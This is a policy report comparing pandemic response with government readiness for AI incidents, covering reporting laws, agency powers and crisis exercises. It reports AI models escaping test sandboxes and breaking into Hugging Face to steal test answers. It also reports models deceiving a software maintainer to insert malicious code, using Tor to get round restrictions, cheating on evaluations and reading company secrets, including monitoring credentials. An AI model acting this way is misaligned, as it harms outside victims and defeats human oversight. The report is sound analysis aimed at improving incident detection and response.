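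China's system would probably be the quickest to stop a domestic company once senior officials had decided to, but it does less to ensure that bad news reaches them. On 3 January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the new pneumonia. An engineer who sees an AI system misbehave may have similar reasons to keep quiet, which could leave officials unaware that they need to act.

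### What companies must report

The strictest duties in force come from California and the EU. The table includes two others that had not taken effect by early December 2026.

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | Deaths or injuries after someone steals or tampers with a model, or after its developer loses control of it; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour reports, a suitable authority such as the police |
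| EU AI Act, since August 2025 | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office |
| New York, from January 2027 | Safety incidents similar to California's | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| US federal cyber rule, not yet final | Substantial cyber incidents and ransom payments by operators of critical infrastructure | 72 hours for incidents, 24 hours for payments | CISA |

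The EU's code of practice, which most leading developers have signed, sets deadlines for the reports that the Act requires "without undue delay". A company should send its first report within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Companies that do not sign the code must still obey the Act. The Act's separate reporting duty for systems in high-risk uses, such as medical devices, is not yet in force.

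California and the EU decide which models to cover partly by the number of calculations used in training. California's threshold is 10^26. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk above 10^25, a tenth as many. These thresholds are easy to check, but they will exclude some dangerous systems if developers learn to build capable models with less computing.

The deadlines for reporting AI incidents are long by the standards of public health, where both the 7-1-7 target and the International Health Regulations allow one day for notification. California normally allows 15 days. But it requires reports within 24 hours when speed matters most, and a company that has just discovered a complicated fault may need several days to describe it accurately.

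The thresholds are a bigger problem, because most of these duties apply only after someone has suffered serious harm. Between May and August 2026, an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice form submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website. Another sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia. Neither episode would likely trigger a report under the California law or the EU code, although officials would want this kind of warning before a more serious failure. Near-misses like these are covered by the voluntary guidance but mostly not by the binding laws.

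A reporting deadline also can't help with an incident that the company has not noticed. According to Hoefer, Anthropic's model sent the false tip in July, and the company detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Stricter notification rules would have made little difference, because notification took only days. An outbreak that took as long to detect, about two months, would have missed the 7-1-7 target's seven-day limit for detection by about seven weeks.

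The federal cyber incident reporting rule shows how long a reporting duty can take to come into force. Congress passed the underlying law in 2022, after major attacks on SolarWinds and the fuel supplier Colonial Pipeline. CISA missed the legal deadline and then expected to finish the rule by September 2026, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). In November the rule was still waiting for White House review, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). Even a finished rule would cover only cyber incidents. If a model sent a false tip to the police through a public web form, the incident would probably not have to be reported.

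### The four steps compared

In an AI incident, as in an outbreak, someone must detect the problem, assess it, authorise a response and act. The table shows how much of this each body could do. The NIST, NSA and British centres could all help with assessment, but they would depend on a company for the evidence.

| Body | What it can detect itself | What companies must tell it | Who signs off | What it can make a company do |
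|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST centre | Dangerous abilities in models it can test | Nothing | NIST and the Commerce Secretary | Nothing |
| CISA | Intrusions into civilian federal networks | Nothing until the cyber rule takes effect | CISA's director, for orders to federal agencies | Very little |
| NSA centre | Foreign hackers; hacking ability in models that developers share | Nothing about their models | NSA's director | Nothing, unless a contract allows it |
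| UK AI Security Institute | Dangerous abilities in models it can test | Nothing | Ministers | Nothing, though ministers have emergency powers |
| EU AI Office | Risks in models it evaluates | Serious incidents involving the most capable models | The European Commission | Hand over information; restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Chinese authorities | Activity on public services they supervise | Serious cyber incidents, usually within four hours | Local governments or the State Council, depending on severity | Suspend a service or business activity |

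Government bodies everywhere are weak at detecting AI incidents. A health agency can find an epidemic without help from whoever started it, because sick people go to hospital. But an AI system that copies itself to another computer or quietly changes records may leave traces only in the developer's logs. Outside victims and security firms will sometimes notice first, so the channel for receiving outside reports is one of the more useful practices the October guidance recommends.

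Company monitoring also has weaknesses. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told Congress in October 2026 that leading developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models in testing, because there is too much data for people to read. The October guidance warns against relying solely on AI for this. Critics also complain that Anthropic and OpenAI depend too much on a few small research groups, including METR, instead of using established firms that respond to cyber attacks. That criticism is only partly fair, since a security firm that can trace an intruder may not know why a model behaves as it does.

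### Staff and exercises

CISA began 2025 with about 3,300 staff and lost roughly a third of them within the year, a larger share than CDC has lost since March 2025. As at CDC, people left through resignations and buyouts as well as layoffs, so the agency had limited control over which skills it kept. CISA would need many of the same specialists for an AI incident that spread through computer networks as for an ordinary cyber attack, and it might have to handle both at once.

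NIST has lost key people too. CIO Dive reported that their departure and proposed budget cuts had raised concerns about its capacity. Congress rejected the proposed 43 per cent cut for 2026, according to Almeida, but funding alone does not bring back experienced scientists. In October 2026, Federal News Network published a commentary titled *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it*. Government pay makes departing staff harder to replace, because people who understand advanced models can earn far more at the companies they would be overseeing.

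The federal government has held few exercises for an AI incident. In June 2024 CISA ran the government's first tabletop exercise on AI security, a four-hour session with more than 50 specialists from agencies and companies. It held another that September. Both focused on how government and industry would share information during a cyber attack involving AI, and CISA used them to write a guide to cooperation, which it published in January 2025. Many of the CISA staff who took part may have left since then.

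Neither session was on the scale of Crimson Contagion, the 2019 pandemic exercise. There appears to be no published account of a federal exercise since then in which officials had to decide whether to stop a company's model. NIST's website carries slides from In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works for US intelligence agencies, on a 60-minute role-play in which a fictional AI system fails in a high-stakes setting. The role-play would be an easy way to start, but the slides do not show that any agency has used it for its own crisis planning.

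### The case for voluntary arrangements

Many officials and companies would see the lack of binding powers as an advantage. Executive Order 14409 rejects "overly burdensome regulation" and relies on cooperation with industry. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, told CIO Dive that voluntary testing would promote innovation and protect national security. It also asked for the NIST centre to have enough resources, so its members want the government to be a capable partner rather than a powerful regulator.

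There is a good argument for relying on companies' expertise, because the engineers who built a system understand it better than any agency does. An order from an official who misunderstands the problem could make it worse. In February 2020, FDA's emergency rules kept hospital laboratories from using their own tests, when a lighter approach would have been better. Voluntary guidance can also change quickly. NIST, NSA and CISA expect new technical solutions to keep changing how companies carry out the agencies' ten practices. A law that prescribed today's safeguards could be obsolete within a year or two.

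That reasoning is much weaker for reporting. A duty to tell a named office about a serious incident within a day does not depend on how the technology works, so it should go out of date slowly. The United States tried voluntary cooperation on cyber attacks for years before Congress decided in 2022 that this approach left the government knowing too little about them.

Companies may be more candid when reporting is voluntary, and Anthropic did report the visa applications itself. But Hoefer points out that a frank report also helps anyone who wants to sue or prosecute the company, because it records what engineers knew and when. In its first message to companies, the task force warned that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated. It has since urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident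 Reporting*, a news item on the website of the software company Emergent. If that is right, the task force has recognised the problem, but a company's lawyers will want to know whether those limits would bind the courts, state prosecutors and the next administration.

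## Two events of 2026 that tested the AI bodies

The government bodies that would respond to an AI incident have had little practice, but two events in 2026 required some of them to act. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had to contain an incident its own testing had caused. In December American and British agencies had to respond after AI companies found weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet.

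### The institute's own incident

To measure how well an AI model can hack, the institute puts it in a cyber range, which is a simulated network, and gives it a task such as finding a protected piece of data. In late July it was comparing a new range with an existing one. Staff ran seven models on the two ranges for a total of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

The models ran on virtual machines sealed off from the institute's other systems, but they had an open internet connection so that they could download tools. Staff had also switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. Testing this way makes sense because a capable human attacker would have internet access, and a test with the filters on would partly measure the filters. The institute had accepted the risk with earlier, weaker models, and concedes that it was too slow to revisit that judgement.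 It does not say in the incident report who approved the set-up.

In ten of the runs, a model acted against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35. In the worst case, a model tried to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer.

| Step | What happened | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|
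| Detect | Security monitoring flags data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from | Morning of 28 July; the activity began on 25 July |
| Assess | Staff start reviewing the model's activity within minutes, then check all 122 runs | From 28 July; the incident report gives no end date |
| Authorise | The institute declares a security incident | 28 July; the incident report names no official |
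| Act | Staff end every run and isolate the machines | 28 July, within an hour of the alert |
| Warn others | The institute tells GitHub, which hosts the software project, and then the public | GitHub before 4 August, exact date not given; the public on 4 August |

Staff responded quickly on 28 July, shutting everything down before they knew the cause, whereas CDC shipped its test kits in February 2020 on the day a third of them failed a check. But the institute was running the models itself, so it could turn them off without anyone's cooperation. In an incident at a company, it would depend on the developer to shut them down.

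Detection was less impressive. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch a test as it ran. Its general security monitoring raised the alert because the model had used Tor to get round some of GitHub's restrictions, and a model that kept to ordinary connections might have gone unnoticed for longer. Detection took three days, well within the 7-1-7 target's limit of seven, but that limit was meant for diseases that take days to pass from one person to the next, whereas a model can contact many people in an hour.

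The institute also had some warning. On 21 July, four days before the activity began, AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. OpenAI disclosed a security incident of its own that day, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Cheating in a test is very different from attacking strangers, and the connection is easier to see in hindsight. Still, the institute already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so it would not have needed new technology to protect this one. Similarly, CDC's influenza laboratory in 2020 had manufacturing procedures that its coronavirus laboratory lacked.

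Both agencies caused the fault with their own work, and people outside the agencies stopped it from doing more damage. State laboratories found that CDC's contaminated kits gave false results and did not use them on patients. In July a human maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

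CDC's fault left most state laboratories without a working test for about three weeks, whereas the institute says that "to the best of our knowledge" its incident caused no real-world harm, in a passage of its technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes. That is the institute's own judgement, but it contacted the people and organisations affected, who could have contradicted it.

The institute was also much more open than CDC. It published its first account in a week, while CDC published its explanation nearly two years after the kits failed. Before publishing, the institute told GitHub, and the two worked together to remove what the model had left behind and notify the users it had approached. Without the date of first contact, it is unclear whether the institute told GitHub within the one day that health agencies aim for.

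### What the institute changed

In August the institute said it would add finer network controls to its cyber ranges and require staff to justify internet access each time. It also promised live monitoring that can block a model's actions, and extra checks that each task is solvable. These checks matter because in some runs a mistake in the instructions had led the model to infer that it could not succeed without going beyond the task. iTnews reported that the institute searched about 40,000 records of past tests, containing nearly four million messages, for similar behaviour it might have missed.

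On 28 September AISI published a new test that simulates this kind of attack without involving real people. In the test, GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Turning the accident into a repeatable test within two months was probably the institute's best response, because it can now check every new model for the problem. The security changes took longer. On 1 October, nine weeks after the incident, the institute described the changes it had made and the work that remained.

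The institute published a further analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, later in October. When it replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that the target was a real, unrelated person. This supports the decision to rely on network controls, since better-worded instructions alone might not have prevented the incident.

The institute and the developer each had a reason to blame the other. On 4 August Anthropic said the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable AI agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). That statement emphasised the testing, but in its own assessment of the incident in October, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute accepted that its design choices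 had partly enabled the behaviour.

An outside review would still be useful. When the institute first reported the incident, it was settling the scope of a review with the non-profit METR. Anthropic has a separate agreement with METR covering three incidents in which Anthropic's models reached real computer systems during other tests. Under that agreement, METR can see records from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with it.

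### Weaknesses in encryption

Most web encryption depends on mathematical problems that are extremely slow to solve without a secret key, mainly those behind RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. A large enough quantum computer could solve both kinds of problem, so NIST has issued standards for post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some encryption now in use. They had told the US government first. They said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public.

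A cryptographic weakness can be serious before anyone can exploit it, because a further improvement might make the attack practical. The best published method for breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve, a common choice for websites, takes about 2^128 steps. A computer that performed 10^18 steps a second would need about 11 trillion years. A method that took 2^100 steps would be about 270 million times faster, and cryptographers would call the curve broken, but the same computer would still need about 40,000 years.

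| Step | Who did it | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately | "In recent months"; the companies are withholding exact dates |
| Assess | US agencies, in consultation with the companies | Start not public; first published assessment on 2 December |
| Authorise | Not public; the companies say they consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when | Not public |
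| Act | NSA tells operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography | 2 December |

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI research on cryptography at NSA's request, Anthropic since October, according to anonymous sources in a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. If they are right, NSA probably knew of a finding that worried it at least a month before its public notice. But the October request may have concerned a different project, because Anthropic was also working on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the new standards, and published that research on 30 November.

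### What officials said and withheld

NSA's notice of 2 December urged operators to "immediately accelerate" the move. Its guidance listed six steps for them, beginning with an inventory of the cryptography they use, according to R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026). It also instructed them to find and remove several cryptographic methods the government had not approved, including some common on websites and in cryptocurrencies. The guidance does not describe those methods as broken (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026).

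NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director also said in a joint statement that day that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" from the discoveries. Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, backed the faster move. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematical cryptography researcher, called such a warning from NSA "quite rare" (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

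Anthropic's lattice research had appeared two days before the warning, so many readers could not tell whether the agencies meant that work or something else. The day after the warning, experts urged calm and said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

Britain cleared up part of this within a day. On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, concerned algorithms now in use, and was unrelated to the lattice research. He had learned of it from the American government through classified channels and would not name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

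NIST (2026), which is responsible for the civilian standards, issued a short statement late that day. It also named no algorithms. Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security specialist, writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that when the statement expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards, it seemed to be referring to the lattice research. He complains that the people who have been briefed are sworn to secrecy, which leaves everyone else to work from hints.

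Keeping secret which algorithm is weak denies attackers a hint about where to look, but that benefit shrank within days. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from NSA's guidance that the discovery may be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, wrote that a reliable source had told him the same type of curve was broken. Attackers may therefore already have the hint, while hospitals still have no official confirmation. If Valsorda and Schneier are wrong, some organisations may be replacing the wrong systems first.

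The secrecy did less harm than it might have because the main advice is the same whichever algorithm is weak. But outsiders can't judge how urgently to follow it. The two companies had expected to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but they now aim to finish by the middle of 2027, and sooner for critical systems. The NCSC has kept its deadline of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. Large technology companies can move faster than hospitals, but these two also know what they found, so their haste is the best public indication of how serious the weakness is.

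The most important success came years earlier, when NIST prepared a fallback. In December 2026 operators already had a second set of standards, whereas in February 2020 the United States had one authorised test and nothing to replace it. Whitehouse estimated that post-quantum encryption protected about 70 per cent of UK internet traffic. There is some doubt about the fallback, since Anthropic said its November results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", but outside cryptographers who examined that research found no threat to cryptography in use.

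### Could the government check the claim?

In this case companies detected the problem and governments assessed it. The agencies were better equipped for this assessment than they would be for most AI incidents, because a mathematical result can be handed over and checked, while the evidence of a model's misbehavior may be in the developer's logs. NSA also breaks codes every day, so its skills do not decay between emergencies as CDC's skill at making test kits did.

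Some results are harder to check than others, as the cryptographer Matthew Green discusses in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026). If an attack runs in a few hours, anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. A method that only makes an attack somewhat faster is much harder to verify. A computer-checked proof helps, but experts still have to confirm that the theorem states the intended claim.

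Whitehouse's word "valid" suggests that somebody in government had done this work, though he did not say whether British experts had checked the result themselves or relied on NSA. Assessing the threat is harder than verifying the mathematics because it requires forecasting how quickly the attack could improve, and the companies have the unreleased models that could improve it. The American agencies made their assessment "in consultation with" those companies, which was sensible but meant it was not fully independent.

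The public can check almost nothing. Anthropic had been able to share more in July, when it published weaknesses in HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and in a reduced version of the AES cipher. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that those findings affected no system in use.

Soghoian asks whether NSA already knew of the weaknesses, since it both breaks other countries' codes and protects American ones. No public evidence shows that it did. Whitehouse called the discovery new, but this is only weak evidence that NSA didn't know, because he would know only what NSA had chosen to share.

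### If a company had stayed silent

None of the main reporting rules would clearly have required either company to come forward, because a mathematical discovery harms nobody by itself. The NSA might have noticed the ability when it tested the models before release, but developers share models for those tests voluntarily.

If both companies found the same weakness, one company's silence might have made little difference, because the other's report would have reached the government anyway. Canada's reviewers valued overlapping outbreak networks for the same reason. But the companies have not said whether their findings match.

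If both had stayed silent, the risk would have grown with time. If, for illustration, a hostile government had a 5 per cent chance each month of finding the weakness independently, it would have about a 10 per cent chance of finding it within two months and a 46 per cent chance within a year. Two companies reached related results within months of each other, so independent discovery is a realistic danger. AISI has also found that the leading models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on hacking, although the gap may differ for mathematics. Delay would also expose more messages. NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, so messages sent before an upgrade stay exposed after it.

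The companies deserve credit for reporting promptly, but this disclosure was easier than most. It demonstrated their models' abilities, and the companies rely on the same encryption as everyone else. A company that discovers its model has deceived strangers has more to lose by disclosing it. The December case is therefore weak evidence that companies would voluntarily report a more embarrassing incident.

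NSA is considering rules that would give it a first look at any significant finding by the companies and require security clearances for sensitive work, according to The Jerusalem Post. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide how such research is done and who sees it. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them, and the rules could not bind a laboratory in another country. A first look would deal with the danger that companies stay silent about what they find, but it would also concentrate knowledge in the agency with the strongest reason to keep a weakness secret. Soghoian wants independent cryptographers to be briefed and free to speak, and wants NIST rather than NSA to speak for the government. That would give hospitals and banks a clearer source of advice, if NIST still has enough experts to provide it.

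## Which lessons carry over to an AI incident

Anthropic and OpenAI knew what they had found when they told the US government about the encryption weaknesses, but in an earlier incident, in July 2026, OpenAI apparently did not know it had a problem. It was testing the hacking ability of two of its models, one of them unreleased, on computers that should have had no internet access. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test.

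The dates below come from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the AI Incident Database, and Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents swapping messages on an improvised board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
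| 11 July | The database's date for the breach |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses that an AI agent has attacked it |
| 19 July | OpenAI's agents exploit a flaw in a machine that hosts their own test environment |
| 21 July | OpenAI says that its models attacked Hugging Face |

*Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, concludes that OpenAI probably learned of the breach only when Hugging Face described it. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had already suspected a leading AI developer because the agent was so sophisticated. CDC likewise learned from outsiders, when state laboratories reported that its test kit did not work.

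Two years earlier, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) had recommended preparing for such an event with a government hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency, a dedicated response unit, inspectors based inside AI companies, and regular drills. It also suggested monthly interviews with researchers at the three to five leading developers, who are often the first to notice a dangerous ability. Later proposals develop parts of this list, and the pandemic reviews suggest how to make them work.

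### Tools to identify an incident

In February 2020 the United States had one authorised COVID-19 test, and one overstretched scientist was running the project that produced it. In an AI incident, the equivalent would be a tool that shows whether an AI system caused an event, which system it was, and whether it is still running. A government could assign a named team to build such tools before an emergency, and pay a second team to build others that work differently.

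Nobody has settled what the tools should look for. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning indicators, including scheming, manipulation and deception. These describe how a model tends to behave, but staff in an emergency would also need to know where its copies are. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that detection relies mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking. It also found that a model may behave differently in a test than in use.

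The July breach is another reason to want a second supplier. OpenAI's agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including sensor credentials for its security monitoring tool. Axios does not report that they used the credentials to disable the tool. But a second tool that relied on the same credentials or logs could have failed along with the first, so a useful fallback would have to run on separate machines, preferably outside the company.

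If two independent tools each miss a fifth of incidents, together they miss one in 25. If each also gives a false alarm on 2 per cent of days, the pair will give false alarms on about 14 days a year instead of seven.

AI companies have good reason to resist a second supplier. It would need access to their logs and perhaps to the model itself, which would give thieves another place to steal from. Many of the people qualified to build the tools work for these companies or might want to, so both teams could overlook the same things. Cloud companies and potential victims avoid some of these problems because they can see an attack without access to the model.

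Cost is a weaker objection. According to CNAS, independent analyses recommend giving the NIST centre between $59 million and $100 million a year, up from about $10 million. Even the top of that range is less than the $111 million a year ASPR expected to spend storing and maintaining ventilators.

### Alerts that go out unless someone stops them

Canada's outbreak-warning network stopped issuing alerts after managers took over approving them, and CDC papers could wait weeks for clearance. One remedy is to send alerts by default. Once an event met written criteria, an alert would go out after a set time, perhaps two hours, unless a named official stopped it and recorded why.

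OpenAI adopted a similar rule for its testing after the July breach. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company will alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and the work will pause automatically if nobody resolves it. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA likewise advises companies to decide in advance how to respond to defined scenarios and to build systems that enforce those decisions automatically.

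Reversing the default prevents delay through inaction, but it does not prevent bad decisions. OpenAI's staff reviewed the alert on 27 June and let the test continue. Under the new rule they could do the same by marking the problem as resolved. A stronger rule would require someone outside the project to agree to continue, and that decision would expire after a few hours. The countdown would also have to start automatically once the criteria were met, because in Ottawa on 30 December 2019 no analyst proposed an alert.

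The main drawback is false alarms. Let p be the probability that an incident is real, L the loss that a timely alert would prevent, and C the cost of a false alarm. An alert is worth sending if pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which is the same as

p > C / (C + L)

If L is 50 times C, an alert is worth sending whenever the probability is above about 2 per cent. An agency that followed this rule could send dozens of false alarms for every real one. Its readers would start to ignore its alerts, which would reduce L and raise the threshold.

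However, C depends on who receives the alert. A warning to security teams at other developers, cloud companies and a few agencies might take each of them an hour to handle, but a public warning that names a company could move markets. It would therefore make sense to reverse the default only for the restricted list, and to give an official a firm deadline for deciding whether to warn the public. Hospitals would still have to wait for that decision, as they did in December.

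An automatic timer can safely pause a company's test, but it should not be able to shut down a power grid. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes accidents, such as many AI agents interacting too fast for people to supervise, from cases in which an AI system deliberately undermines human control. For accidents, it recommends circuit breakers, automatic interventions that people can quickly reset, like trading halts on a stock exchange. Against a system that resists, officials would escalate step by step, with authorisation, because the measures range from isolating a network to cutting off power.

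### A legal duty to report

OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report the July breach. Arnold and Llerena examine the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which define the same four categories of reportable incident. Three require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the breach meets all these conditions. They add that officials often need a report to find out whether the conditions apply. There is no federal duty to report incidents involving internal models, according to IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*.

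Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a definition of an incident that does not depend on harm. Before releasing a system, its developer would write a "national security case" setting out claims about what the system cannot do and the evidence for them. Any event that weakened one of those claims would be an incident. For example, a company might claim that its model cannot help someone without security training attack critical infrastructure, then discover the model guiding such a person through an attack on an electricity substation.

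Under Ortega's proposal, the company would have to notify a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at most, through a contact point staffed day and night. The first notice would only need to describe the event, its effects and the company's response. The agency could then coordinate containment, investigate the cause, and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

Ortega takes these rules from other industries where an accident could kill thousands. American nuclear operators must notify their regulator within one to 24 hours, depending on severity, and laboratories have 24 hours to report the escape of a genetically engineered organism. The rules also cover near-misses. In 2024 a nuclear plant reported that a backup containment structure had not worked for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown.

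Congress is considering a slower version, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House in June. It would give developers seven days to report dangerous activity to the Commerce Department, which would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*.

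Even a 24-hour reporting deadline would have saved only a few days in July, because OpenAI discovered the breach so late. A duty to report near-misses might have done more. If the 27 June alert had counted as a near-miss, an agency would have known about the problem 13 days before the breach. But Ortega's proposal covers only publicly available systems, and an unreleased model did most of the hacking in July.

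The breach seems to have strengthened support at CNAS for mandatory reporting. In November 2025, CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* argued that government could manage AI risks without heavy regulation if it developed situational awareness, the ability to change policy quickly, and readiness for incidents. It recommended preparing a plan for mandatory reporting in case voluntary arrangements proved inadequate. Eight months later, days after OpenAI's disclosure, two CNAS researchers called for mandatory reporting that would cover internal models.

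The best argument against a reporting duty is that it could discourage companies from looking for problems. A company that must report whatever its risk assessments find has a reason to assess less carefully, unless the law sets a minimum standard. Ortega acknowledges a similar weakness, that developers could report less by making fewer claims, and suggests that the agency review each case before release. Arnold and Llerena would let companies send a short notice first and a full report later, and would combine reports anonymously.

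They also suggest that events like the Hugging Face breach may allow slower reporting. That seems too relaxed, because OpenAI's agents were breaking into the company's own systems on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

The agency might also come to see incidents as the companies do, because it would depend on them to explain their reports. In February 2020, FDA similarly relied on CDC's assurance that the country had enough testing. A hotline that also took calls from victims and company employees would provide a check on the companies' accounts. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The National (2026). But two days after OpenAI's disclosure, the FBI would not say whether OpenAI had done the same, and neither OpenAI nor the White House had answered.

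### Staff and powers agreed in advance

A report helps only if the recipient can act on it. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that a government with only some of the capabilities it needs "may effectively hold nothing". The paper criticises the usual practice of ranking threats by likelihood and impact and preparing for those at the top, as Britain did with influenza. The British risk assessment excludes emerging threats more than two years away and those estimated to occur less than once in 100,000 years. Experts disagree too much about AI for such estimates to be reliable.

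Mengesha and colleagues use scenarios only to work out what a government must be able to do:

1. Choose broad classes of crisis. They used loss of control, concentration of power, and the use of AI in biological and cyber threats.
2. Describe scenarios that differ as much as possible within each class, for example in whether anyone intended the harm.
3. List the capabilities a response might need, such as containing a model that is already in use.
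4. Rate each capability in each scenario. Is it relevant, could a competent government use it without preparation, and could anything replace it? How effective would it be, and what would its side effects be?
5. Choose a rule for setting priorities, such as favouring whatever helps in the most scenarios without doing much harm.

The pilot rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, and its results are meant as illustrations. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. But when the rule counted only capabilities that would decide the outcome, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing a model in use qualified in 32 per cent. Twelve of the 13 capabilities needed preparation.

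Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities. If each of the 12 has a 90 per cent chance of working, and failures are independent, the chance that all 12 work is 0.9^12, or about 28 per cent. At 99 per cent each, it rises to 89 per cent. This is a reason to design a response with fewer essential parts.

Mengesha and colleagues' method lists what a government needs, but they say a separate audit must establish what it has. Governments that stopped at the list could repeat the mistake of the rankings that put the United States first for preparedness. The method also does not specify when to act. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

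Naming a lead institution for each type of crisis would take little effort, but HHS never named one for its data network. Agreeing on the government's emergency powers is harder. Wasil and colleagues want the government to use the first 48 hours of a crisis to halt development of the dangerous system, secure its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and convene experts. American officials have no clear legal power to order such a halt.

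A permanent power to shut down AI systems would be open to abuse. A president could use it against an unfriendly company, and Mengesha and colleagues include the concentration of power in their list of crises. The power would be safer if each order applied only to a named system, a judge had to review it, and it lapsed after a week unless the legislature approved it, as Britain's emergency regulations do.

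Engineers at the AI companies are the obvious recruits for a standby staff, but some would have to judge their own employer. Full-time government staff would be more independent, though the government would have to pay them through quiet years and keep their skills current.

Officials may also hesitate to use a power because of the damage it could do. Gruetzemacher argues that they are more likely to authorise a drastic shutdown if they know the country can cope with it. Preparing for an AI incident would therefore include arranging backup power and secure supplies of food and medicine, which would also be useful in other emergencies.

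### Exercises whose findings someone tracks

Britain had finished acting on only eight of the 22 lessons from Exercise Cygnus by June 2020, and outsiders could not check its progress. CNAS and Wasil et al. both recommend regular exercises for AI incidents, and CNAS also wants a formal way to review real incidents and learn from them.

Some suitable exercise formats already exist. RAND, a research organisation, runs exercises called Day After AGI (artificial general intelligence), in which participants act as the president's senior national security advisers and recommend a response to an AI crisis. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After-Action Report* (2024) reports the findings of a large cyber exercise, most of them meant to guide improvements by CISA and its partners. After an AI exercise, someone outside the responsible agency should record who must fix each problem and by when, and follow up until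 it is fixed.

The exercise should begin with an ambiguous first sign, as South Korea's did in December 2019. Participants could receive the alert that OpenAI's staff saw on 27 June and have to decide whether to stop the test.

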